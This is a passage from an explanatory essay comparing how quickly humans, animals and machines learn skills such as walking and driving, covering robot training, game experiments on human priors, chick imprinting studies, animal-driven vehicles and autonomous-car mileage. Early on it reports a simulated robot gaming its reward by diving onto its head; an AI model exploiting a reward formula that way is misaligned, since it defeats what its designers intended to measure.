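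Walking may be unusually easy for machines to learn. Smith and colleagues mention a robot hand that needed 13,000 years of simulated experience to learn to solve a Rubik's cube. The A1 shows that a machine can learn a useful movement from very little practice, but not that it could learn every movement with so little.

### What the engineers supplied

The A1's 17 minutes leave out a good deal of help. Its network never had to work out how hard to drive each motor. It chose a target angle q*, and a simple controller converted this into a turning force τ:

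τ = K_p(q* − q) − K_d q̇

Here q is the joint's current angle and q̇ is its speed. The first term pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the second slows it down like a shock absorber. The engineers set K_d to 10 because, in simulation, a value of 1 made the robot unstable and 20 kept it from reaching the target speed. They also confined each joint to a narrow range around a sensible standing position. Without that limit, the simulated robot made no progress.

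The researchers also had to change the reward. At first it depended on speed in whatever direction the robot was facing, and the robot learned to score well by diving onto its head. The researchers then changed the formula to count only movement along the ground. When the robot fell over, a routine from an earlier project stood it up again, and when it strayed too far, a person carried it back.

ANYmal and the humanoids had even more help, because they practised in a simulator that already contained the laws of motion. Engineers gave ANYmal extra rewards for longer steps and adjusted the scoring when it dragged a leg. Seo and colleagues cut the reward terms to fewer than ten, from the 20 or more common for humanoids, but these still covered foot height, torso angle and posture.

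The training times also cover only the run that worked. Seo and colleagues explain that engineers typically train a network, try it on the robot, find out what the simulation got wrong and start again. The team wanted to cut training to 15 minutes largely because it expected to repeat the training many times. Smith and colleagues tested their settings in simulation before the real robot took its first step, and the 17 minutes don't include that testing.

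Toddlers also get help, since they inherit legs and stepping circuits and have adults to catch them. But their bodies keep growing while they learn, and no one scores their steps. The A1's 17 minutes, like the teenager's 20 hours, cover only the practice itself and leave out what the learner started with. This time, the omission makes the machine look better.

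## Experiments that give both learners the same start

A fair test of how a teenager and a driving system learn would give both the same starting knowledge and assumptions, and then the same experience. Nobody has run that test, but researchers have come closer with video games and newborn chicks. Some disguised a game so that people couldn't use what they already knew. Others built human-like assumptions into a machine, or gave chicks and machines the same things to look at from the start.

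### Hiding what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple platform game. The player moves a figure up ladders and across platforms, past spikes and a pink monster, to fetch a key and open a door. The researchers then made versions that looked or behaved differently but had the same layout and shortest route. They recruited 120 new players for each version and asked them to finish quickly, without telling them the goal.

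| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Gravity pulls sideways | About 3 minutes | More than 3.3 |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | About 3 minutes | More than 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Textures hide which surfaces the player can stand on or climb | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
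| Dangerous things look pleasant, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| As with the textures, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the real objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All the information about objects hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

General assumptions helped players more than particular facts did. Knowing that keys open doors was useful. Nearly everyone fetched the key first in the ordinary game, compared with 42 of 120 players when it looked like a plain block. But players lost more time when they could no longer assume that things that stand out are worth investigating, or that things that look alike behave alike.

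The 20-minute average probably understates how hard the last version was, because the researchers limited play to half an hour and many players gave up, even after the pay was raised from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the route.

However, the 20 minutes doesn't measure how long a person with no prior would take, because a disguise can mislead people as well as deprive them of information. Players did worse when the hazards looked like ice cream than when they were plain blocks, so a false assumption hurt their performance more than a missing one. Decoy blocks may also mislead people into investigating things that don't matter.

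People also kept many useful assumptions in the 20-minute version, including that things fall and that the left arrow moves the figure left. When Dubey and colleagues made the game even harder by also reversing gravity and scrambling the keys, they struggled to finish it themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning systems of 2018, so the researchers tested one on a smaller game. They rewarded it for finishing and for curiosity. It needed about 4 million actions with either ordinary or disguised pictures, while people needed about 3,000 with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with disguised ones. In further tests, the system did no worse when the researchers hid the objects' meaning, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things stopped looking alike.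 Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, whose built-in tendency to treat matching patterns the same way is a small prior.

In the smaller game, the machine needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did, and disguising the game cut that to about 600 times. In the larger game, hiding everything about the objects slowed people elevenfold. If it had the same effect in the smaller game, people would need about 33,000 actions, and the machine would still need 120 times as many. Priors clearly explain part of the human advantage. The rest could come from a better learning method or from the priors that people kept, and this design can't separate the two. The experiment also tested only one type of machine, which is now eight years old.

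### Building the assumptions in

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a game-playing program, EMPA, that starts with assumptions about objects, movement and goals modelled on those that psychologists find in young children. For example, it assumes that a game contains different types of object, that some of them chase or flee, and that objects affect one another only when they touch.

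EMPA has to work out which set of rules governs the game in front of it. It scores each candidate set, θ, using Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ)

Here s is everything EMPA has seen and a is everything it has done. A set of rules scores well if it makes what happened likely. EMPA then looks for the most informative thing to try, which is usually to bring together two types of object it hasn't yet seen touch. Once it has a good guess at the rules, it simulates possible moves and chooses a plan.

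EMPA's prior lies in the choice of candidate games, even though the researchers set p(θ) to the same value for every candidate. With ten types of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, but picking one of them takes only about 125 bits (log₂ of that number), or 125 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions. A network that starts from pixels has to search vastly more possibilities, including worlds with no objects at all.

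Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so the people couldn't recognise a key or a monster either. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79 of the 90. Double DQN, a standard reinforcement learning network, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game where the player has to find a key while dodging monsters, people and EMPA could finish within 500 steps. Double DQN needed 100,000 steps to win four levels and never won the fifth.

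The games also reproduced the difference LeCun describes in his cliff example. People and EMPA touched deadly objects only a few times before learning to avoid them, while Double DQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times.

This is good evidence that a machine can learn some games as quickly as people if it has suitable assumptions. It doesn't show that ordinary neural networks would do so, because EMPA isn't one, and it differs from Double DQN in its method as well as its assumptions. When the researchers replaced EMPA's exploration with random moves, it failed about as many games as Double DQN did, so it needed both its assumptions and a way to use them when deciding what to try.

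EMPA also had advantages over the people. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to find them in an image. The games paused until it chose its next move but kept running while people thought. Most importantly, the researchers described its candidate rules in the same language that defines the games, so the correct rules were nearly always among them. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work with a language that fits the task less closely.

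### Two hours of Atari

Some networks learn quickly without being given such assumptions. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested one on a benchmark that allows 400,000 frames, or about two hours, of play in each of 26 Atari games. The system learns a world model that predicts what each action will lead to. It searches through these predictions before it moves, and it reassesses old experience with its latest model.

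The benchmark scores each game as

(machine's score − random player's score) ÷ (human score − random player's score)

so 0 means random play and 1 means the human score. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43. Two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, supply over 40% of that average, so the median of 1.29 is a better guide. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games.

Some of its failures were severe:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human | Random player |
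|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 99.8 | 69,571.3 | 24.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,974.0 | 42,054.7 | 68.4 |
| Frostbite | 1,136.3 | 4,334.7 | 65.2 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 0.0 |

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* links such failures to the priors in Dubey and colleagues' experiment. A person has some idea of what might earn points, but a system without one may have to find a reward by chance before it can learn what produces it. This explanation seems likely for Private Eye, where none of the nine systems in Wang and colleagues' comparison scored 2% of the human total. It explains less about Freeway, where several older networks scored above 20.

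Beating the human score in two hours doesn't mean learning as fast as a person. Tsividis and colleagues say people need only a few minutes to become competent at such games, though by "competent" they mean much better than random and making real progress. The benchmark limits the machine's practice but compares its result with a fixed human score, so it can't show which learner improves faster.

Systems of this kind get much of their practice by replaying and imagining experience, and Byrnes thinks a comparison with people should count that practice. For example, if AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the other 39,999,900, he would still want to know about all 40 million. He adds that people take in little of what is in front of them while replaying a memory, so for them replay takes the place of new experience.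 His objection seems right if the question is whether the machine learns the way a brain does. An engineer who is short of real data has less reason to care, because imagined practice doesn't wear out a car.

### Raising chicks and networks on the same views

Experiments on newborn chicks come closer than games to showing how a learner would do with no earlier experience, because every human player already has some. Chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent, so Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University can control everything they see.

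In a 2013 experiment, Wood hatched chicks in darkness and moved each one to its own white chamber, 66 centimetres long, with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object the chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on, or become attached to, the first such object they see. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar one. Wood measured which object the chick stayed near.

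The test was hard because, on most trials, the unfamiliar object looked more like what the chick had seen, pixel by pixel, than the familiar object did from its new angle. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* that 87% of the chicks still recognised their object across the changes of view.

To give networks the same experience, the laboratory rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what a virtual chick would see as it moved. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, trained networks on these pictures without labels. Networks trained with five different methods, each using 10,000 pictures, scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best network had ten layers and scored 88.9%.

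Some of that ability came from the networks' design. A convolutional network with 34 layers scored 76.1% before any training, with its connections still random, and a ten-layer one scored 60.1%. But a four-layer network went from 52.5%, barely above chance, to 77.2% by learning that pictures seen within about 300 milliseconds of each other probably show the same thing. Transformers, a more general design that doesn't assume nearby parts of a picture belong together, also reached or passed the chicks' level. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) had already concluded that they are not.

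They based this partly on a rough count of the images a chick sees. If its visual system learns from ten images a second and it sleeps half the time, it takes in about 430,000 on its first day and 3 million in its first week. The networks had at most 80,000 images, and the best design stopped improving at about 20,000, about half an hour's worth for a chick. But Byrnes's point about replay applies here too. The training program went through the images 100 times, so a network with 80,000 images processed 8 million in all.

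The networks also had help with the test that the chicks did not have. To score the networks, the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 angles, then tested it on pictures from the twelfth. The chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object before the tests. Pandey and colleagues reply that the classifier only measures what the network has already learned, and the networks still beat chance when the classifier was trained on labelled pictures from a single angle.

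They also ran a test without labels. They measured how accurately each system could redraw the two objects, expecting it to redraw the familiar one better. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers did, but the difference was small. If the errors follow a bell curve, comparing the convolutional network's errors on a single pair of pictures would identify the familiar object only about 57% of the time. Combining many pictures, as a chick can during a 20-minute trial, would help. This is reasonable evidence that the networks learned something relevant, but it doesn't show that they did as well as the chicks.

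In 2013 Wood concluded that the newborn brain contains machinery for recognising objects. Pandey and colleagues, including Wood, now think that general machinery for learning from sequences of images is enough. The networks show that this is possible, but not that chicks learn this way. Spontaneous activity in the eye has already shaped a chick's brain by the time it hatches, so the brain isn't random. Chicks may also have inborn preferences. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (2026) describes a model in which several weak biases together guide an animal's choices before it has any experience.

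Later work has looked for limits that chicks and networks share. A shared weakness is more informative than a shared success, because two very different methods can both reach the right answer. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024), chicks recognised solid-looking objects but failed with line drawings of them. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, by Pandey, Wood and Wood, used line drawings to argue that transformers have the same constraint. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) extended the method to shape and found that transformers could learn it from simulated views of a single object.

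The equivalent evidence for humans is weaker because no one can raise a baby in a white box. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026) found, using brain scans, that the visual cortex of two-month-olds already distinguishes categories of object. But by that age, infants have spent two months looking at an ordinary home.

### When the machine has to move

The networks in those experiments learned from pictures collected by a virtual chick, which the researchers had programmed to keep its gaze on the object as it walked and to turn its head in every direction when it stopped. A real chick has to decide for itself where to go and what to look at.

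The learning system did much worse when Pak and colleagues put it in control of the virtual chick. They raised 312 virtual chicks for a million steps each in copies of the 2013 chambers. Every real chick imprinted on its object, but only 37% of the virtual chicks did, and only 5% recognised the object from new angles.

The real chicks' apparent advantage may partly reflect a difference in motives. Pak and colleagues rewarded the virtual chicks for finding new or unpredictable things, whereas imprinting makes a real chick stay near something familiar. The virtual chicks also had very small visual networks, with only two convolutional layers.

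In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) dealt with the difference in motives by rewarding each virtual chick according to how much of its view the object filled, which made the virtual chicks approach the object much as real ones do. This time the object appeared against a single patterned background during training. Real chicks still recognised it on new backgrounds. None of the virtual chicks did, with any of the kinds of network the researchers tried, because they had learned the object and its background as one thing.

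This is the best evidence from the chick experiments that animals have an advantage other than how much they see. The advantage could be a better learning method or an inherited tendency to separate objects from their backgrounds. Matching the learners' experience after hatching can't show which it is, because it doesn't match what they had before hatching.

These results also come from small networks trained from scratch in 2023 and 2024. Samantha Wood (2026), in *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, reports that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when general-purpose networks are paired with suitably structured bodies. The talk's abstract gives no success rates, so it is unclear how much this narrows the gap.

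### From games and chicks to driving

A driver has to recognise a van from the side after seeing it from behind. In the chick experiments, a network learned that kind of skill from pictures equivalent to half an hour of looking, so learning it is unlikely to be the reason driving systems need so many miles.

Garimella and colleagues' result is more worrying for a driving system, which has to recognise a pedestrian in front of a hedge, a bus or a shop window. However, the experiment deliberately showed its virtual chicks only one background, while recorded driving includes thousands, so objects are not tied to a single background. The problem could still arise with rare objects, which a system may have seen in only one setting.

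The games resemble driving more closely because the player has to act. A learner driver relies on several of the assumptions that Dubey and colleagues hid, such as which surfaces can take a car's weight and that one lorry will behave much like another. An experiment can't hide these from a teenager on a real road, and the elevenfold slowdown applies only to that game. EMPA's assumptions would also need changing to suit traffic. They are that everything that matters is visible and that objects of one type behave identically, but a parked van can hide a child, and two drivers in identical cars may do different things at a junction.

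Players could also make fatal mistakes and keep playing. They died more than three times on average even in the ordinary version of the platform game, where they could use all their prior knowledge. A learner driver has to avoid fatal mistakes from the first lesson, but has help that both game experiments withheld. Dubey and colleagues didn't tell players the goal, and Tsividis and colleagues told theirs little more than which keys to press. Tsividis and colleagues note that people learn games even faster by reading instructions or watching an experienced player. A teenager has usually spent years watching other people drive, and then has an instructor who explains what to do.

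## Whether driving is a skill evolution never prepared anyone for

Cars are too recent for natural selection to have shaped the skill of driving. If teenagers still learn it quickly, that looks like evidence that people have a good general method of learning. Sutskever made a similar argument to Patel in November 2025, but he based it on mathematics and programming and was more careful about driving.

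### Sutskever's argument

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. When people are good at something that mattered to their ancestors for many millions of years, the reason may be a prior supplied by evolution.
2. When people learn quickly and perform reliably in a field that didn't exist until recently, evolution can't have supplied a prior for it.
3. Mathematics and programming are recent fields, and people learn them well.

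Conclusion: people may simply have "better machine learning, period".

The third step is about how well people and AI models learn. Sutskever agreed that AI models already beat the average person at mathematics and coding, but he thought people learned better, from fewer examples and with more robust results.

He accepted that the first step covers a lot of what drivers do. He is fairly sure that as a five-year-old excited about cars, he could already recognise them well enough to drive. He had spent most of his time at home and seen little variety, so he allowed that evolution, rather than learning, could explain this ability. He said the same about movement. By his own test, then, driving is a mixed case, because it is a new activity that consists largely of seeing and moving through space, which are very old abilities.

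The second step is the weakest. A new field can draw on old abilities. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for algebra, but it may have prepared people to use language and follow a sequence of steps, and algebra needs both. People also invented mathematics and programming languages, and they tended to keep the versions that other people could learn. Europeans gave up Roman numerals for arithmetic partly because Arabic ones are much easier to calculate with. A field built this way would suit human minds even if nothing in them had evolved for it.

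To test the argument properly, researchers would need a task that is new to the learner and can't be done with an old skill. Such tasks are hard to find for people but easier to create for animals, and several laboratories have had animals control vehicles.

### Goldfish on wheels

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev built a water tank on wheels that a goldfish can drive around a room. A camera above the tank tracks the fish. When the fish is close to a wall of the tank and facing outwards, motors move the vehicle in that direction at a constant speed. If the vehicle gets too close to the edge of the enclosure, a laser scanner overrides the fish, so the vehicle never crashes, according to Raspberry Pi's *These fish can drive their tank to get treats*.

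In the first study, published in 2022, six goldfish each had about a dozen half-hour sessions in which they earned food by driving to a pink board on the wall. Science News reports that they averaged 2.5 successful trips in their first session and 17.5 in their last, and that their routes became faster and more direct. They still reached the board when they started from random places, when the researchers moved it to the other side of the room, and when boards of other colours hung on the other walls. So they hadn't just memorised a series of movements.

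That comes to about six hours of practice, less than a third of the 20 hours LeCun allows a teenager. But the fish had a much easier task, and the six hours leave out some of their preparation, so the difference doesn't show that goldfish learn better than teenagers. ASME's *Fish Learns to Drive a Robot* explains that the researchers had already taught the fish that a coloured target meant food.

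Another reason for caution is that the design turns swimming towards a target into driving towards it, so a goldfish can do well with a skill it already has. A fish that knows nothing about vehicles could see the pink board through the side of the tank and swim towards it. It would end up at the nearest wall, facing outwards, and the vehicle would carry it to the board.

The fish did have to learn some things. In their early sessions they swam erratically from side to side, and they had to make sense of a dry room seen through water and plastic. But the researchers, quoted by NoCamels, describe the result as a fish transferring its existing sense of space to a new environment.

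### Turning the steering

A follow-up experiment lets us judge how much the fish learned about the vehicle itself. Liu, Givon and colleagues (2025), in *Whole Body Motor Adaptation in Goldfish Using Fish Operated Vehicle*, first trained fish on the normal controls. Each session had six trips of up to three minutes, and a fish had at most 25 sessions, or 7.5 hours, to reach a set standard. Over three sessions in a row, it typically had to complete at least four of the six trips, head within 15 degrees of the target, and cover less than 4.5 metres on a 2.5-metre journey.

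Of the 20 fish in the three groups, 15 reached the standard, three died before reaching it, and two never did. (The paper also gives a total of 12 fish, which doesn't match its group sizes.) The median fish needed 24 sessions, one fewer than the limit of 25.

The researchers then rotated the steering. In the largest group, the vehicle moved 45 degrees to the right of the direction the fish was facing, so the fish had to swim towards a point well to the left of the board to reach it. A second group had a rotation of 45 degrees to the left, and a third had one of 90 degrees. The table gives the researchers' fitted estimates for the typical fish.

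| Steering | Trips completed out of six, at first | By the end | Error in direction, at first | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3° on average, but very variable | 3° |
| Rotated 45° | 1.9 | 3.4 | 11° | 0° |
| Rotated 90° | About 0 | 1.3 | 57° | 7° |
| Rotated 45° again, after a return to normal | 2.4 | 3.7 | 11° | 3° |

Untrained fish completed almost a third of their trips in the first session. Some of those would have been luck, but we would also expect this result if swimming toward the board were sometimes enough to reach it.

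The 45-degree result shows that the fish also learned something new, because their old habit now took them the wrong way and they corrected for it within 15 sessions. When the researchers restored normal steering, the fish at first erred by about 6 degrees in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues take this after-effect as a sign that the fish had formed an internal model of the rotation and were still compensating for it. The evidence for the after-effect is thin, because only seven fish reached this stage and the 94% interval for the error runs from 17 degrees on one side to 3 on the other, which includes zero.

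With a 90-degree rotation, the fish got much better at choosing a direction but still completed fewer than one trip in four. The fish drove worse the further the controls departed from ordinary swimming, which suggests that much of their success at driving had depended on its similarity to swimming. However, the 90-degree group had only three fish, and they were already used to normal steering. Fish that started with the rotated controls might have found them easier.

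Even a rotation isn't completely foreign to a fish, because a current can also carry it somewhere other than where it is pointing. The researchers suggest using the vehicle to imitate water flows.

People and other mammals usually relearn an adjustment like this faster the second time, an effect called savings, but the goldfish didn't. They began the second rotation slightly better than the first, but their error in direction then shrank by only 2.4 degrees a session, compared with 6.5 the first time. Liu and colleagues point out that a better start leaves less to learn. That could explain the result for the number of trips, but not for direction, where the fish started both times with an error of about 11 degrees. Fish may adapt by a different mechanism from mammals, or seven fish may be too few to show the effect. Either way, it is doubtful that goldfish can show how a teenager learns to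 drive.

### A driver that needs no lessons

Silkmoths show how much an animal can do with a vehicle that suits it. In *A simple behaviour provides accuracy and flexibility in odour plume tracking*, Ando and Kanzaki put male silkmoths in the cockpit of a small two-wheeled robot. The moth walked on a floating ball, and the robot copied its movements. Tubes on either side brought in air carrying a female's scent.

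Male silkmoths drove the robot to the source of a scent 60 centimetres away in all 12 trials with normal controls, taking a median of 35 seconds. They had not been taught to drive. A male silkmoth walks forward when it smells a female and zigzags when it loses the scent, and the robot turned these inborn movements into driving. In an earlier experiment, the moths still reached the source when the researchers made the robot pull to one side, according to the University of Tokyo.

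When Ando and Kanzaki swapped the controls for the left and right wheels, the robot went round in circles. Their experiment shows that an animal can drive a vehicle skilfully on its first attempt, without any learning, as long as the vehicle suits what the animal already does. It doesn't show that moths can't learn reversed steering, because each moth had only a few minutes.

### Rats and their upbringing

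The University of Richmond's driving rats had slightly more to learn. Their car was a clear plastic food container on wheels, with an aluminium floor and three copper bars at the front. A rat completed an electrical circuit by standing on the floor and putting its front paws on a bar. The left bar drove the car left, the middle one straight ahead and the right one right, and letting go stopped it. The reward was a piece of Froot Loops cereal.

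According to the University of Richmond (2019), 17 rats took part. The researchers trained them step by step and gradually lengthened the trips. Snopes' *Here's How Researchers Trained Lab Rats To Drive Tiny Cars* (2022) says the longest trip was 110 centimetres, after about a month. Corrigan's *Watch these rats enrich their lives by driving tiny cars* reports second-hand that the rats had three five-minute sessions a week for eight weeks, which would total two hours.

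Muenz, in *The Latest from the Lab That Taught Rats to Drive*, explains that rats in the first cars could press a bar only by turning to face the way they meant to travel. Like the goldfish, they could partly rely on heading for the food, although their skill seems more artificial because rats don't usually move by pressing bars. The laboratory later built cars with levers to test whether rats could learn that the left lever means left without turning that way themselves. Kelly Lambert, who runs the laboratory, describes in *I taught rats to drive* rats that began by pressing a lever and went on to steer to a chosen destination. She gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how much slower they were to learn with levers.

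The more useful result for the teenage-driver comparison is about the rats' housing before and during their lessons. Some lived in ordinary laboratory cages, and others lived in large ones with ladders, toys and other things to explore. *Enriched environment exposure accelerates rodent driving skills* (Crawford, Knouse and colleagues, 2020) reports "more robust learning" in the rats from the large cages. Lambert put it more strongly in the university's announcement, saying that the rats from ordinary cages failed their driving test.

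Neither kind of cage contained a car, yet the kind an animal had lived in affected how well it learned to drive, even among animals of the same species given the same lessons. The number of lessons a learner needs is therefore not a clean measure of what its species inherited or how good its learning method is.

The reason the richer cages helped is less clear. Rats that lived in them stayed interested in the car even after the food stopped coming, so they may have been more motivated as well as better at learning. Lambert also worries that an animal kept in a standard cage is abnormal. If so, the experiment may show the harm of a bare cage more than the benefit of a stimulating one.

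### Babies who steer by leaning

Human infants have driven too, and they provide the most direct evidence that the type of controls affects how well people drive. The WeeBot is a motorised seat that a baby steers by shifting its weight. *Development of robotic mobility for infants* (Larin, Dennis and Stansfield, 2012) reports that babies without disabilities, aged 5 to 10 months, got significantly better at driving it and at heading for a goal. Babies who used a joystick did worse on every measure.

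A baby who wants a toy already leans towards it, so the WeeBot turns an existing movement into driving, much as the goldfish tank does. With a joystick, the baby has to learn that a small movement of one hand takes the whole body across the room. *Forward first* (2024) cites earlier observations of children as young as six to eight months using a joystick to drive powered wheelchairs towards a goal. Even so, the joystick appears to be harder, though Larin and colleagues described their results as preliminary.

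Both groups of babies had human brains and were learning something new, so if one group learned more easily, the most likely reason is that its machine suited them better.

### Cars built for people

Engineers have been designing cars to suit people for over a hundred years. The driver sits upright behind a large window, facing the direction of travel. Turning the top of the steering wheel to the right takes the car right. Shachar Givon, who led the first goldfish study, told Live Science in *Wild video shows goldfish 'driving' a water-filled car in weird experiment* that a person who had never heard of cars would soon realise that the wheel affects where the car goes.

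Roads suit people as well. Painted lines make the edge of the lane easy for people to see, and the letters on signs are big enough to read in time. American road-design guidance generally allows drivers 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and start braking. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), a car covers 75 metres in that time, so engineers make sure drivers on a fast road can see at least that far ahead, plus the distance the car needs to brake to a stop.

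This help is built into the task, not into the genome or a teenager's memory. Someone who counted everything a teenager had inherited and learned would still miss it, and would credit the teenager's brain with some of the engineers' work.

A driving system benefits from some of the same design. Cameras also pick out white lines on dark tarmac, and sight lines long enough for a person's reactions are more than long enough for a computer's. Engineers can also change what the machine senses and controls, for example by adding laser scanners or letting it choose a path instead of turning a wheel. But they have to fit the machine to existing roads, where some signals are meant for human readers. A teenager can easily understand a handwritten "road closed" sign or a police officer's wave because other people produced it for someone like them.

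The fit is far from perfect. In the interviews by Day and colleagues, most new drivers still had trouble with gears, steering or road position after passing the test. Steering is less natural than it looks. Someone who wants to walk to the right just heads that way, but a steering wheel sets how sharply the car turns. In a simple model, the rate at which the car changes direction is

ω = (v / L) tan δ

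where v is its speed, L is the distance between its front and rear wheels, and δ is the angle of the front wheels. If the speed doubles, the same wheel position turns the car twice as fast. To change lanes, a driver has to turn the wheel one way, then the other, and then straighten it. The goldfish had nothing like this to learn, because their vehicle could set off in any direction without turning first.

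### Old parts and new parts

Some of what a driver does is very old. Animals were steering through gaps and around obstacles long before there were people. They also had to judge whether something was about to hit them, and the geometry of that problem is the same for a lorry as for a charging animal. An object of width W at distance d takes up an angle of roughly θ = W/d in the eye. If it approaches at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of Wv/d². Dividing the first by the second gives

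θ ÷ (Wv/d²) = d/v

which is the time left before it arrives. The width has cancelled out, so an eye that can compare an object's apparent size with how fast it is growing doesn't need to know how big or how far away it is. An animal that had evolved or learned this trick for predators could use it on traffic unchanged.

High speed is new, however, and it makes the same trick less reliable. For a given time to impact T, the distance is vT, so the rate of growth becomes W/(vT²). Five seconds before impact, a car closing at 30 metres per second grows in the driver's view only a fifth as fast as an equally wide object closing at 6, roughly human running speed. The driver therefore gets a weaker warning of the faster object, with the same time left to act. No human ancestor moved at motorway speed, and the Virginia teenagers who practised less had only 2.5 hours on fast roads, so neither evolution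 nor practice had prepared them well for it. This may contribute to the high crash rates of new drivers.

Mirrors are new too, because a driver has to look forwards to see what is behind, and the curved mirrors on many cars make other vehicles look smaller and therefore further away. The rules of the road are the newest part, since nothing about a red light or a give-way line would make an animal stop. Teenagers learn most of these rules through language, often from a handbook before their first lesson, so the 20 hours don't include that study either.

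Sutskever's argument applies to these newer parts, and people do learn them well enough to drive. But learners practise steering, mirrors and rules together, in a car designed to make them manageable, so we can't tell from a figure for the whole skill how quickly people learn the parts evolution didn't prepare them for. A video game with disguised objects comes closer to isolating that kind of learning, and people were eleven times slower at it when they couldn't use what they already knew about objects.

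## How large the gap is once childhood is counted

Learner drivers have much of what helps them before their first lesson. Some of it comes from evolution, which we can't measure in hours, but we can count the hours of childhood. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 93,000 waking hours in sixteen years (16 × 365 × 16 = 93,440), and 20 hours of lessons add very little to that total.

The figure is a little high, because small children sleep more than that. It also counts every waking hour, including meals, as preparation for driving. If only a tenth of those hours taught anything useful for driving, the total would be about 9,300 hours, and any ratio of a machine's experience to a child's would be ten times larger.

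### Miles driven

Companies report miles, so a comparison needs an assumed speed. The table uses 30 miles per hour.

| Count | Miles | Hours | Compared with 20 hours | Compared with a childhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless cars, the round figure used in June 2026 | 200 million | 6.7 million | 330,000 to 1 | 70 to 1 |
| The same, October 2026 | 300 million | 10 million | 500,000 to 1 | 110 to 1 |
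| Tesla customers using supervised self-driving | 10 billion | 333 million | 17 million to 1 | 3,600 to 1 |
| Tesla's robotaxis, December 2026 | 10 million | 333,000 | 17,000 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives the totals of 200 million miles for Waymo and 10 billion for Tesla. Sundar Pichai, who runs Waymo's parent company Alphabet, said in late October that Waymo's total had since passed 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Customers sat at the wheel and watched the road for Tesla's 10 billion miles. The robotaxi total that Kothari reported for Tesla is separate and a thousand times smaller.

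Counting childhood shrinks every ratio by a factor of about 4,700, far more than any plausible change in the other assumptions would. The assumed speed matters less, though 30 miles per hour is probably too fast for city taxis. At 12.5 miles per hour, the average in one of Waymo's city driving datasets, 300 million miles would take 24 million hours, or about 260 childhoods.

A worse problem with these ratios is that they grow as Waymo's taxi service attracts more passengers, even if the company never trains on the added miles. A measure of how well a machine learns shouldn't depend on demand for taxis. Waymo adds about 50 million miles every three months, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At 30 miles per hour, that is another 18 childhoods.

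### Miles used in training

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Waymo's researchers trained networks on 447,000 hours of recordings covering 5.6 million miles. They used only miles driven by human safety drivers, so none of the 300 million driverless miles could have been in this training set.

That is about 22,000 times the teenager's 20 hours and close to the "hundreds of thousands of hours" that LeCun gave for systems that copy human drivers. But it is less than five times the hours in a childhood.

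The same driving data can be counted as 447,000 hours or 2.4 million, depending on whether overlapping footage is counted once or every time it appears. The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second pieces, then took a 16-second window from each piece every 1.5 seconds. In each window, the network received five seconds of traffic and had to predict the next eleven. This produced 541 million overlapping training examples, which would last 2.4 million hours if played end to end.

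The study doesn't show that 447,000 hours are enough to learn to drive a taxi. The networks received a list of nearby road users, with their positions and speeds, from a separate system that interprets the cameras and laser scanners, and the hours leave out whatever that system needed to learn. The researchers tested the driving in 30-second simulated scenes. Failures kept falling as they used more computation for training, so the best network could probably still have improved.

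### Practice in a simulator

Besides recorded driving, engineers use simulators, which come in two main kinds. Some produce the images and laser readings that a real car would receive, as Waymo's does. Others leave out the scenery and represent traffic as boxes moving along lanes, which takes much less computing. General Motors trains driving systems in simulation at 50,000 times the speed of real life, according to its *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time*. At that speed, simulating as many hours as a child is awake during childhood would take less than two hours.

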